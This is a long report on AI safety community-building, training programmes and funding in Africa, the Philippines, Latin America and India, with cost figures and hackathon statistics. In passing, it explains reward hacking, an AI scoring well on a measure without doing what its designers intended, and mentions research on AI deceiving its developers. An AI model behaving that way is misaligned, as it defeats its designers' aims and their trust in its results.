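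Earlier, smaller projects contributed to this community. Two participants in Condor Camp's South African event worked on evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute through a Cape Town group, according to Manifund. Not every attempt to build a community in Africa went as well. *Update from the EA Residency in Zanzibar* describes a temporary gathering of effective altruists. A commenter on it thought that many such efforts had been "off the mark" and that residents particularly disliked the new town where they stayed. The commenter saw communities in big cities such as Abuja and Nairobi as a better sign of the movement's health.

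### Volunteers in East Africa, Nigeria and Zambia

Most of the continent's newer groups have much less money. AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer-run group, received over 150 applications in 2025 and accepted 40 learners, of whom 22 completed the course. Its founders paid for everything themselves. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* describes a backlog of unfinished learner projects, warns that the group could become inactive, and asks for between $500 and $5,000. $5,000 is about a quarter of the budget for one fellow in Cape Town.

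The group was still operating when it wrote this, but its account is unusually frank about how a programme can fail. Demand was strong, but the group turned most applicants away because it had too few facilitators. It mainly lacked time from people who already had other jobs, so more publicity would only have brought in more applicants it couldn't accept.

Nigeria has at least two groups. AI Safety Nigeria, founded by Ayuba Tuodolo, organised what it calls the country's first AI safety summit, with the head of the national information technology agency as the main speaker. It also set up reading groups at two universities and, in December 2025, started a series of training and mentoring sessions. It had raised almost no money in the previous year. In Manifund's *Learn & Launch*, the group lists low retention, a lack of mentors and strain on its small team as its main risks.

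AI Safety Nigeria believes that failure would mainly mean some people missed out on training. Araujo would probably see a further risk, since he advised new groups to build a track record before approaching important officials. It is too early to tell whether the summit won the group a useful ally or used up a chance to make a better first impression.

The group adapts the subject more than many courses do. A session in Abuja in July 2026 covered reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. The *Abuja Learn & Launch Series* (2026) describes how the organisers introduced the idea through hospitals that earn rewards for the number of patients they treat and anti-poverty schemes that count recipients instead of measuring whether their lives improve. Nigerian officials may already know these problems well, and the examples illustrate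 the technical idea without changing it.

AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded in 2025, also starts from local examples, such as loan decisions and medical advice based on foreign data. But it aims to send people to MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and other programmes in the hubs. It advertises more than six university groups, but also says it plans to have four to six in its first year. Students can take a free four-week online course that requires four or five hours a week. The organisers promise to tell students if AI safety is not the best path for them, which is the kind of honesty the Indian team asks for.

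In Zambia, two founders held their group's first public meeting in Lusaka in June 2026. They used an existing international series of AI meetups, which gave them a format and an audience. One founder explained how language models work and why they make false statements, and the other covered safety and governance. A graphic designer worried that beginners would rely on AI before learning their craft, and a teacher worried about students' critical thinking. Participants asked for workshops on writing prompts and checking answers. The meeting was a reasonable start, but a group that follows its audience's requests could end up teaching people to use AI instead of working on its dangers.

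The groups may also know little about each other. An organiser at AI Safety Nigeria learned of one African researcher's new centre only when a reader mentioned it in an online discussion. A shared directory like the one the Indian team recommends would cost almost nothing.

### A comparison from Manila

WhiteBox Research in the Philippines published goals before its first course and figures after it, so it is a useful check on the Indian and African accounts. Its founders, Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic, wanted to train people in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Tan had helped found the Philippine effective altruism group in 2018, and Urzo had attended an early round of MATS online. They chose Manila partly for its low rents, English speakers and easy visas, according to Manifund's *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in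 Manila*.

The founders borrowed a good deal from the hubs. A co-founder of ARENA, a technical training programme, advised them, and they gave participants problems from a list by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. But they taught one narrow subject rather than giving a broad introduction, and they met in person for eight hours on Saturdays. They also used visual puzzles, programming tasks and interviews to look for able beginners. They accepted 13 of 53 applicants. Those accepted were 21 on average, and ten went on to the research phase.

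Four participants came third in an international hackathon on testing AI security, with advice from Kyle Reynoso, a member of staff. Another participant and Reynoso were on a team that won a hackathon on AI and democracy. These results are better evidence than the participants' average rating of 9.5 out of 10, because the judges came from outside the programme. But Reynoso was a machine learning engineer, so he may deserve much of the credit.

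The founders first hoped to produce at least three people capable of serious interpretability research within nine months. By July 2024 they had a more modest goal, which was to get at least one participant into a half-time or full-time AI safety fellowship, job or grant by the end of the year that the person wouldn't have got otherwise. Few programmes publish forecasts that could later be proved wrong, but the founders gave themselves a 75% chance of meeting this goal, according to Manifund. They gave only a 54% chance that participants would solve or make substantial progress on at least four open problems by the end of September.

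WhiteBox supports some of the Indian team's observations but complicates the one about money. Participants got about $178 for five months of 10 to 15 hours a week, less than a dollar an hour, yet most stayed. Low pay may matter less to 21-year-olds in a short, part-time course than to graduates choosing a career, which is the situation the Indian team was mainly describing.

Araujo, who decided to give WhiteBox $12,000, predicted that its main difficulty would be finding experienced mentors. WhiteBox did find three outside mentors, who needed to spend only about 45 minutes a week with each person or pair. Tahimic left because of ill health, one funder rejected the founders, and another showed no interest.

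Manila has since gained other programmes. TARA, a 14-week part-time course that teaches ARENA's material, accepted about 75 people for a 2026 round in six Asia-Pacific cities, according to Kyriacos. Manila is the only one of the six in an LMIC. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) reported that AI Safety Diliman, a newer group in Metro Manila, held an event in May 2026 for projects on AI and Philippine law, work and public debate. Technical courses may be easier to import because neural networks work the same way in every country, whereas labour laws differ.

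### What the programmes copied and changed

| Programme | Who led it | Who paid | Taken from the hubs | Changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA, Kenya | A Kenyan lawyer with degrees from Nairobi and Harvard | Mainly hub philanthropy | Seminar and mentored fellowship | African recruits; work on African policy | Some went to fellowships abroad |
| African Hub, Cape Town | A university and a research centre | British and Canadian governments | Hackathons, fellowships, testing of models | Focus on elections, surveillance and harm to women | Courses and research under way |
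| Cooperative AI fellowship, Cape Town | AI Safety South Africa | AI safety funders | PIBBSS's method, foreign mentors | Location and easier entry for some nationalities | Ten fellows finished |
| AI Safety East Africa | Volunteers | The founders | Courses in technical safety and governance | Facilitators from Africa | 22 of 40 completed; group short of money |
| AI Safety Nigeria | A founder and a small team | Mostly unpaid work | Reading groups, mentoring | Examples from hospitals and aid | A summit, training sessions, two reading groups |
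| WhiteBox, Manila | Three local effective altruists | AI safety funders | Advice from ARENA, Nanda's problems | One subject; Saturday classes for beginners | Ten of 13 reached the research phase |

Most programmes with paid staff or fellows had leaders with strong connections to universities or funders abroad. Such leaders might run better programmes, or funders might find them easier to trust. AI Safety East Africa's completion rate of 55% is lower than the share of participants who reached WhiteBox's research phase. But the East African group worked across several countries without a budget, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of its teaching.

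### Where Indian and African organisers disagree

The Indian team recommends that a community be about 70% experienced people and 30% newcomers, to keep standards of reasoning high. AI Safety Hub Nigeria advertises that no prior expertise is necessary, and the Zambian group began with the basics. A group in a city with only two people who know the subject can't follow the 70:30 rule, at least in person. ILINA and WhiteBox partly solved this problem by selecting beginners carefully and bringing in mentors from elsewhere.

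The programmes also disagree about whom to recruit. The Indian team wants to draw on engineers, while ILINA's recent seminar was about governance and the Nigerian groups welcome lawyers, officials and communicators. Both approaches could be right, because countries have different strengths. Cape Town's might be low costs and easier visas, which attract talent from other countries.

The teams disagree more deeply about whether the ideas themselves need a local introduction. The Indian team says people discover effective altruism because of its ideas and stay because of the other people. Organisers in Cape Town and Nigeria usually begin with local examples involving elections, loans or hospitals. The Indian team mostly talked to people who had already found the movement, so it would have heard little from those put off by how it presents itself. The African organisers have not shown that local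 examples bring in more people, or people who stay longer. One of them could test this fairly cheaply by advertising the same course with and without local examples at similar universities and comparing who applies and who finishes.

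## One hackathon format in seventeen cities

The Global South AI Safety Hackathon in June 2026 came closer to a comparison between cities than any of these separate programmes. Apart Research ran it as one of its short AI safety research contests, which it uses to find people for longer programmes, ending in a fellowship of four to six months. Teams had 48 hours to write a four-to-eight-page report on technical AI safety, AI security, responsible AI or AI governance. People could work from home or at a venue in one of 17 cities in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Apart received 216 projects. It called the venues hubs, but this report calls them sites to distinguish them from hubs like Berkeley and London, since they were only places to work for a weekend.

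### How the Bogotá site worked

*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) gives the fullest account of a single site. Jose Gelves, a political scientist, had never attended a hackathon when he began organising this one six weeks beforehand. He had 179 applicants for roughly 40 places. He accepted about 60 because he expected some to drop out. On the first day, 33 came, and 25 of them worked on the 11 reports the site submitted.

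The weekend cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee, and nearly half went on food. Apart paid about $3,030 of the total. It also covered the prizes, judging and online platform, which the total doesn't include. Gelves wasn't paid.

He added to Apart's basic format by recruiting judges and speakers from employers such as OpenAI, Google and the UN's development agency. Almost all of them were Colombian or lived in Colombia. He thinks this did the most to attract strong applicants, because they could see people from their own country doing the work. He also wrote to WhatsApp groups and about 50 professors. LinkedIn advertisements cost $177 and brought in one application.

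Applicants had to answer an extra question about which problem they wanted to work on and how they would start. Gelves says the answers predict project quality better than credentials do. He may be right, but he doesn't compare the answers with the scores, and he never saw what projects the rejected applicants would have written.

He rented a large house instead of a conference room, paying $528 for three nights. Participants from other cities could sleep there, and on the last night 12 people worked until 5 am.

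That last day was also the Sunday of a national election, which Gelves had not planned for. One of the strongest people he had accepted had to work at a polling station, and others arrived late or left early. The internet connection was unreliable, so participants used their own mobile data. He had no credits for computing or AI models, so they also paid those bills themselves. Some people in Bogotá could afford that, but it would exclude many students elsewhere. He also didn't publish a list of participants in advance, which made it hard to form teams. One top participant left partly for this reason.

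Afterwards, 14 of the 16 people who answered a survey said they were trying to move into AI safety. Gelves advises caution about this result. If none of the 17 participants who didn't answer were trying to, the share is 42%. Some of the 14 were probably interested already, since he had favoured applicants with some experience of the subject.

### What the city table can show

Gelves also published results for all 17 cities, using Apart's records.

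| City | Projects | Prizes and honourable mentions | In the top tenth | In the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bengaluru | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cape Town | 14 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bogotá | 11 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mérida | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| São Paulo | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hanoi | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
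| Guadalajara | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Santa Cruz, Bolivia | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harare | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lusaka | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Florianópolis | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Da Nang | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dodoma | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bogotá row covers only teams that worked at the site. The other rows use the location participants gave, so they may include people who worked at home.

In Bogotá, 6 of 11 projects (55%) placed in the top fifth, compared with 2 of 21 (10%) in New Delhi. With so few projects, luck matters a great deal. The 95% intervals, which are the ranges of underlying success rates that fit these results reasonably well, are about 28% to 79% for Bogotá and 3% to 29% for New Delhi, using Wilson's method for small samples. If these had been the only two cities, and their projects had equal chances, a gap this large would occur about one time in a hundred.

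But nobody chose this pair in advance. Seventeen cities make 136 possible pairs, and at least one would probably look striking by chance. A fairer test compares Bogotá with the whole group. Across the 17 cities, 30 of 129 projects (23%) reached the top fifth. If every project had a 23% chance, a city with 11 projects would place six or more about one time in 40. The chance that at least one of the 17 cities would have a result that unusual is roughly one in eight. Bogotá's organisers may well have done something right, but luck could also explain the result.

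The smaller cities' results are even harder to interpret. Da Nang's only project placed. Guadalajara and Santa Cruz each had five projects and none placed, which would happen about a quarter of the time to a city with five average projects.

The regions look similar. Latin American cities placed 31% of their projects in the top fifth, compared with 19% each for African and Asian cities, but the Latin American figure falls to 24% without Bogotá. Countries within a region differ more. Vietnam's three cities placed 6 of their 17 projects in the top fifth, while India's two placed 4 of 35, though this is another comparison chosen after seeing the results.

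Counting winners would be a worse way to rank regions, because Apart reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Colombian teams took all three Latin American places, including one that worked remotely from Cali. The three winners from the other regions also came from outside the 17 cities, so a team could win without a site nearby.

### How the sites differed

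Even if Bogotá's success wasn't luck, the table can't show what caused it, because the sites had little in common beyond the task and the deadline. Anyone could register in Bengaluru, according to Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, whereas Gelves turned away about two-thirds of his applicants. Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) advertised the New Delhi event as a single day at an engineering college. The Bengaluru notice also promised judges from the participants' own region. If regional judges scored their own region's projects, a place in the top fifth partly reflects how generous they were.

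The results give little support to two of the more obvious explanations, a shared house and experienced organisers. Apart Research also advertised a site in Florianópolis where participants could live together for the weekend, but it produced only two projects, though one reached the top fifth. Cape Town's organisers had hosted an Apart hackathon in November 2025, announced in AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart* (2025), and another early in 2026, but their city placed 3 of 14 projects in the top fifth, about the average.

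Mentoring is a third candidate. Gelves believed that Bogotá was the only site with expert mentors throughout the weekend, but the organisers in Mérida and Guadalajara had mentors throughout too. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes three months of preparation by a team of volunteers, including introductory talks. A practice session on the first day showed that many participants expected to build a product, so mentors could steer them towards research early. Free venues kept the cost to about $35 a person.

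None of the 65 participants had research experience in AI safety. Montalvo and colleagues count 19 projects, five more than the table gives for the two cities, perhaps because some teams gave other locations. One project ranked in the top fifth and four in the top half. The organisers consider this notable for beginners, which is fair, but if the 19 projects had been average, nine or ten would have ranked in the top half.

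The Mexican team wanted to reach newcomers and ran the event mainly in Spanish so that English wouldn't keep them out, whereas Gelves looked for people who were already prepared. Selection therefore seems to explain the gap better than effort or mentoring does, though two reports aren't enough to be sure. The ranking also doesn't measure much of what the Mexican organisers were trying to do. One of their teams won a place in Apart's fellowship, and several research centres and the Jalisco state government have since taken an interest in the group's work.

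Gelves had enough applicants for a better test. He could have picked the 80 strongest, drawn lots for 60 places, and asked all 80 a year later what they were doing. The World Bank's *Decoding Bootcamps* used a randomised trial to evaluate a programming course in Medellín, so this kind of study is feasible in Colombia.

### Courses repeated across countries

A hackathon lasts a weekend, so a longer course repeated in several countries might show more about how training affects careers. The closest example is ML4Good, an eight-day residential bootcamp for about 20 people. A French organisation started it in 2022, after its founder had also tried hackathons, talks and online courses and decided that a bootcamp brought the most people into full-time AI safety work for the money spent. ML4Good has since run camps in countries including Germany, Britain, Brazil and Colombia. A camp costs about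 €30,000 on average, or €1,500 a person, and venues are cheaper in Brazil and Colombia.

After the first two camps, the French organisation EffiSciences reported that 16 of 36 participants had become highly involved in AI safety. No matching figure seems to have been published for Brazil or Colombia, though one would be very useful. ML4Good (2026) names employers that have hired its former participants, such as the UK's AI safety institute and the European Commission, but gives no numbers or countries. ML4Good asks all participants to complete follow-up surveys, so it may already have the data.

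When Condor Camp went from Brazil to South Africa, it saw a risk that its format wouldn't "translate", and brought in local advisers and organisers to reduce that risk. One result is available for both countries. Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa* reports that a quarter of participants in each had gone on to build AI safety communities, though in South Africa that is only six people. This is mildly encouraging about organising, but it doesn't show whether graduates in both countries can find jobs.

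AI Safety Collab, a course of weekly discussion groups, had 234 participants around the world in 2025. According to AIS Collab Germany, 32 of them were in London, nine in Bengaluru, three in Abuja and two in Kigali. The organisers have not reported results by country, but they report that about a quarter of the people they accepted finished the first of two earlier German rounds, and 46% finished the second.

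AI Safety East Africa did better, at 55%, but it turned most applicants away while the German organisers accepted nearly everyone, so the comparison is unfair. Still, it suggests that a high dropout rate in Nairobi or Lagos may not have a local cause.

### Time, talent and money

Gelves argues that the work in Bogotá was limited by his own time, not by talent or money, because he fitted it around a full-time job. After the event, people wanted to continue, and he couldn't keep up with them.

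His evidence on talent is mixed. The 179 applications show plenty of interest, and the site's projects did well. But technical teams told him they needed more in-person help, and he explains that Colombia has few top technical people in AI safety, most of whom live abroad.

The weekend cost as little as $104 a person only because nobody paid the organiser. Suppose he worked half-time for six weeks. At half of the $3,000 a month that the Buenos Aires group has proposed for full-time senior staff, his labour would be worth about $2,100, and the cost per person would rise to about $167. Keeping a community going all year costs much more, because a full-time organiser at the Buenos Aires rate would cost $36,000, more than ten times the weekend's budget.

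Gelves asks funders for a salary so that he can organise full-time. The shortage of organiser time is therefore largely a shortage of money for salaries, but a funder who read only his conclusion could mistakenly pay for more hackathon weekends instead. Money might not solve the whole problem, because he has also been looking for an experienced co-director and hasn't found one.

### Sending founders abroad

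In *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, CalEA proposed in August 2026 that people who have already founded AI safety communities should move for three to six months to cities without one. Each of these "free agents" would bring a budget and a standard playbook on topics such as venues, courses and publicity. A local person would own the new organisation from the start and earn a competitive local salary, and the free agent would keep advising by video after leaving. CalEA thinks one free agent could start three or four communities a year.

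The case for having outsiders start communities rests on places where nobody local has volunteered. Most support for new groups goes to people who apply for it, so a city with many able engineers but no volunteer gets nothing. CalEA, who isn't Portuguese, started a community in Lisbon and found that interested people were already there and "just needed somewhere to go". Another outsider did the same in Singapore. Both cities are in high-income countries, so they are weak evidence about Addis Ababa or Lima, two of the suggested destinations.

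Visas could also be an obstacle for the visitor. CalEA notes that most foreigners can stay in Egypt for only 15 days, which makes a six-month posting in Cairo difficult. Georgia lets many visitors stay for a year.

One commenter was sceptical of the whole idea, arguing that a new community needs local knowledge and networks, and that existing organisations could provide a veteran's advice by expanding their support for new groups. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an essay mainly about North American cities, points out a related difficulty, which is that people who can set up a hub well usually have other valuable things to do.

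The Bogotá hackathon mostly supports the commenter's view. Gelves relied on Colombian judges, professors and WhatsApp groups, which a newcomer would have struggled to find in a few months. For the rest, frequent advice from a more experienced colleague was enough for a first-time organiser. A playbook could have reminded him to publish a participant list and ask for computing credits, but he wouldn't have needed a foreigner to deliver it. Local knowledge does have limits, since a Colombian organiser overlooked an election in the country.

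But Bogotá already had Gelves, and CalEA is mainly concerned with cities that have no one like him, where a visitor might persuade someone to start. A funder could first advertise a paid local post with remote advice, which is cheaper, and send a founder only where no good candidate applies.

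## Grant records and dependence on foreign funders

The salary Gelves wants in Bogotá would probably have to come from abroad. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of AI safety programmes in Latin America as well as in the hubs. It publishes records of many of its grants, most of them under its old name, Open Philanthropy. These records are good evidence of what it agreed to pay, but they contain little information about what the money achieved.

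### What the largest funder has paid for

Open Philanthropy gave Condor Camp, the programme for Brazilian students, two grants of $301,197 and $652,465, for a total of $953,662. This is more than the Brazilian researcher's 2026 map lists for Open Philanthropy's grants to all of Latin America, which is roughly $800,000. Adding three other grants widens the gap.

| Recipient | Based in | Amount |
|---|---|---|
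| Condor Camp, smaller grant | Brazil | $301,197 |
| Condor Camp, larger grant | Brazil | $652,465 |
| AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM | Mexico | $390,155 |
| AI Safety Argentina | Argentina | $77,000 |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Spain | $110,000 |
| Total | | $1,530,817 |

The Observatorio researches AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* describes work in both the European Union and Latin America, so only part of the Observatorio's grant belongs in the total. The table may also omit some grants.

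The researcher may have overlooked the larger Condor Camp grant and the Argentine one, because the other three add up to $801,352. The match could be a coincidence, since five grants can be combined in many ways. Either way, the region has received nearly twice as much of this money as the map shows, and 88% of it went to the two programmes that later closed. The Argentine scholarship, which is still growing, received 5%.

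The sums are small by the standards of the hubs. In March 2025, the month of the Argentine grant, one research centre in London received about $1.65 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). That is more than the five Latin American grants combined.

### Roughly one per cent

Nobody seems to have published the share of AI safety philanthropy that reaches LMICs. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the best totals by funder but doesn't break them down by country. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%.

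The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, lists its grants in enough detail to estimate the share going to LMICs. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million in grants, including $369,000 (1.1%) for the ILINA Program in Kenya, the only recipient clearly based in an LMIC, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI part of the round at about $29 million, and ILINA's share of that would be 1.3%. In 2026 SFF recommended up to $580,000 for ILINA out of $63.13 million, or 0.9%.

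About 1% is therefore a reasonable estimate for this funder, which supplied only 6% of the 2025 money. Coefficient's share could be quite different. Its five known Latin American grants, made over several years, total less than 0.4% of what it gave in 2025 alone, but that figure excludes any grants to Africa and Asia.

The estimate probably misses some spending in LMICs. SFF doesn't list recipients' countries, and an organisation in London may pay a researcher in Lagos. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 mostly small grants by November 2026, some of which may have gone to people in LMICs. Large grants are missing from the records too. In a discussion of Jacco's *Historical EA funding data*, one commenter thought Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. If the missing grants went mostly to the hubs, LMICs' true share is lower than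 the estimate.

### When one funder stops

The charitable fund set up by FTX's founder became a major source of AI safety money within months of its launch. When the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. Effective altruism groups in Latin America cancelled outreach, and some of the region's organisers left for good.

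Total funding fell less sharply. According to a commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, grants for long-term and existential risks were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, and grants for building the movement were 21% lower. But a programme with one funder loses all its funding if that funder stops, even if the field as a whole loses only a fifth. An organiser in London could then look for work at another AI safety organisation nearby, but there may not be one in Recife.

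A less dramatic change in funding can have the same effect. The Long-Term Future Fund, which typically gave between $10,000 and $150,000, made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, according to Manifund. It closed in August 2026. EA Funds, which ran it, has started a successor, but a small group that had planned around the old fund would have had to find another funder in the meantime.

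SFF tries to make its recipients less dependent on it through matching pledges, which it pays only as other donors contribute. It scores applicants higher if they accept these pledges. All of ILINA's $369,000 in 2025 was unconditional, but $459,000 of its $580,000 in 2026 was a matching pledge. Its guaranteed money fell by two-thirds in a year when SFF's round nearly doubled. If the pledge matches donations one for one, ILINA has to raise another $459,000 to collect the full pledge. Matching pledges are a sensible way to diversify funding for an organisation that knows other donors, but one in Nairobi may find it hard to raise the match.

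### Whose agenda it looks like

The Brazilian researcher thinks that local institutions are wary of AI safety programmes because nearly all the funding comes from American donors close to effective altruism. A university or ministry may not want to look like a branch of someone else's project. This is one observer's judgement, but it is plausible, and such wariness would affect policy work most. Officials might be less willing to meet a group's first policy specialist because a foreign grant pays her salary.

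Foreign money doesn't always have this effect. Cape Town's African Hub also depends on foreign funders, but they are the British and Canadian governments, and the hub launched alongside the G20's ministerial meetings (fundsforNGOs, *South Africa Hosts Launch of Africa's AI Safety, Peace, and Security Hub*, 2025). A government funder may give a project standing that a private donor can't, though some people will also distrust the foreign ministry of a former colonial power.

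Coefficient says that by default it donates all the shares it gets from investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it won't profit from the policies its grantees support. This addresses the concern about profit, but a Brazilian official could still ask why an American foundation should help set Brazil's priorities.

### Applicants whom funders already know

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, doesn't reply to most proposals. Manifund's bulletin marks only six of its 13 funders as taking general applications, and those six expected to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the 13 funders' expected total of some $1.85 billion. The share open to applicants is somewhat higher than that, because Coefficient also invites applications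 for particular kinds of work, including training programmes and local groups.

Personal judgement matters even where anyone can apply. Applicants can be sure of a place in SFF's main round only if they first get a smaller, faster grant from one of about 40 people whom SFF has given budgets. More than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants. ILINA received $210,000 from SFF in 2025. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, already knew people in the hubs whom funders could ask about him.

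Relying on references is reasonable because evaluators have little time, fraud is possible, and a proposal is weak evidence of whether someone can run a programme. But references are easiest to get for people who have already visited a hub, so an able organiser who has never left Kampala looks riskier than she is. One critic, who estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants, wants funders to read applicants' work directly and send scouts to places the funders don't know. Scouts would add to the cost of each grant, though probably not by much if one person covered a whole region.

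Some funders exclude LMICs outright. The $5 million safety fund run by Mercor, a data company, accepts only applicants based in the United States or Britain. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US government agencies, is open only to American universities. Germany's GTR AI Safety Fund, by contrast, has no geographic focus and accepts a proposal of one to three pages.

### Getting a grant into India

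India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010, which Parliament tightened in 2020, requires anyone with an educational or social programme, such as a student group in Bengaluru, to register with the home ministry before accepting foreign donations. To register, a group must normally have existed for three years and spent at least 1.5 million rupees (roughly $16,000) on its main activities. A younger group can instead ask for permission to accept a specific sum from one donor for one project.

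Registered groups must receive the money through an account at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi. They can spend no more than 20% of it on administration, and they can't pass any of it to another organisation.

These rules conflict with the usual way of starting an AI safety group, in which a few volunteers get a small foreign grant in their first year. In many countries, new groups without legal status of their own commonly use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives grants on their behalf. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative does this for ILINA, and the Cape Town fellowship budgeted 8% of its costs for such a service, about $1,640 per fellow. Under the Indian rules, a charity can't pass foreign grants on to smaller groups in this way, and money that an American sponsor sends to India still counts as a foreign donation.

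Naming a person as the recipient doesn't avoid the Indian law either, because the law covers both organisations and individuals who run programmes. Open Philanthropy made its Mexican grant to a person, Angela Aristizábal, and an early African one to Abungu.

Several lawful routes remain:

- A foreign programme can generally pay a stipend directly to an Indian fellow, so remote fellowships are simpler than grants to local groups.
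- An Indian company can sell research or teaching to a client abroad, because the law treats a genuine fee differently from a donation. Calling a donation a fee would be illegal.
- A group can work inside a government-owned university, many of which are exempt.
- Indian donors can pay, and the law on foreign contributions then doesn't apply.

All of these favour individuals and established institutions over new communities. An organiser would need to consult a local lawyer before copying a hub's funding plan. A funder who wants quick results in India would do better to start with people or universities that can already receive the money.

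### Development agencies, science councils and banks

The African Hub's two funders, Canada's IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry, are the most obvious alternative to philanthropy from effective altruism hubs. Their five-year programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development, also funds a three-year Asian observatory that started in February 2026. Perera (2026), in *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development*, defines "responsible" AI as safe, rights-based, sustainable, inclusive and suited to its context.

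Safety is one of the observatory's several aims. It will compare countries' data, computing power, skills and regulation, and must consider women, people with disabilities, Indigenous communities and the environment. A group that studies fraud or unsafe medical chatbots would fit in easily, but a group that studies how an AI might deceive its developers would find it harder to show that its work is relevant. Four established organisations run the observatory, so a student group would more likely join as a junior partner than get its own grant.

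Governments do fund some technical work on advanced AI. AI Safety South Africa won $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute for research on evaluating models, more than the $117,000 it received from Open Philanthropy for general support. But the British grant pays for one research project, while general support can cover rent and an organiser's salary.

National science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research, but the Brazilian researcher found no budget lines specifically for safety. A professor could apply for money to study reliable machine learning, which councils already recognise as computer science. This option would suit a university laboratory better than an independent community, since councils usually pay researchers through universities.

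Regional banks and technology companies have more money but different aims. CAF, a Latin American development bank, and Amazon's cloud division backed LatamGPT to strengthen the region's own AI capabilities. Safety researchers might persuade such backers to add testing to a model they already fund, which would probably be easier than asking them to fund a separate safety institute.

### Whether the money would do more good in hubs

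Funders may still be right to concentrate on Berkeley and London, because mentors and employers are there, and a fellow who meets them may be much more likely to get a job.

Training in LMICs isn't always as cheap as average incomes suggest. The Cape Town fellowship cost $20,500 a person for three months, including travel and accommodation. If the $77,000 Argentine grant paid only for the first six scholars, it cost about $12,800 a person for a similar number of working hours. For comparison, Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2025) describes $380,800 in grants for a laboratory with a summer fellowship. The laboratory would need at least 19 fellows to bring its cost per person down to Cape Town's.

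Comparing the value of fellowships requires both the cost per fellow and the increase in each fellow's chance of an AI safety career, but no programme has published a reliable figure for that increase. Suppose, as an invented example, that a $20,500 fellowship in Cape Town raises the chance by 5 percentage points. Each additional career then costs $410,000. A $40,000 hub fellowship would cost less per additional career if it raised the chance by 15 points (about $267,000), but more if it raised the chance by 8 points ($500,000).

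Condor Camp's two grants come to nearly $480,000 for each of the roughly two participants who, according to its survey, held AI safety positions. This rough measure is harsh, because the grants may also have paid for the camp in South Africa and more of the students could enter the field later. But some might have entered it without the camp, so the result gives the sceptics some support.

They also assume that money is the scarce resource. In 2026, SFF recommended more than twice the highest amount it had estimated, and Coefficient was allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks. Funders could therefore pay for good programmes in both places, and the time needed to check an unfamiliar applicant may be a bigger obstacle than money. AI Safety East Africa had raised nothing towards its $5,000 goal with 29 days left on its Manifund appeal.

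BlueDot's rapid grants of up to $20,000 suit such a group better, because the form takes about 15 minutes and a decision takes five days on average. A funder could give a dozen groups $5,000 each and follow their graduates for two years. The grants would total $60,000, slightly less than the cost of three fellows in Cape Town.

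## Surveys and records on universities, migration and public attitudes

A grant can pay for a student's time, but how well she can use it also depends on what her university lets her study, who can supervise her and which countries will let her in. Records on these matters cover far more people than any programme's report does. Few are specifically about AI safety, so they are better evidence of who can follow the hubs' advice than of what happens to people who do.

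### Subjects decided by exam rank

In India, an exam largely decides what an engineering student can study, whereas the advice to study mathematics and machine learning assumes that students choose their subjects. About 1.5 million people sat the national engineering entrance exam in 2025. The top scorers could take a second exam for roughly 18,000 places at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most prestigious engineering colleges.

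Applicants list combinations of college and subject in order of preference. A computer then works down the exam ranking and gives each applicant the highest choice still open, with separate rankings for groups that have reserved places. Computer science at the best-known IITs fills first. Someone with a slightly lower rank may have to choose between civil engineering at a famous college and computer science at one that employers abroad don't know. Some colleges let a few students change subject after the first year if their grades are high enough.

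This is less of an obstacle than it looks, because people can learn machine learning outside their degree, and 80,000 Hours says talented people move in from other quantitative fields. But an organiser who recruits only in computer science departments will miss able students who wanted to study there but narrowly failed to get in.

Finding a supervisor may be harder. In 2018, India's University Grants Commission, which regulates most of the country's universities, issued rules that scored academics' research for hiring and promotion. The rules gave no points for posts on LessWrong and at most 7 for a paper at a conference abroad. A science paper in a recognised journal earned 8 points, plus a bonus that rose with the journal's impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite the journal).

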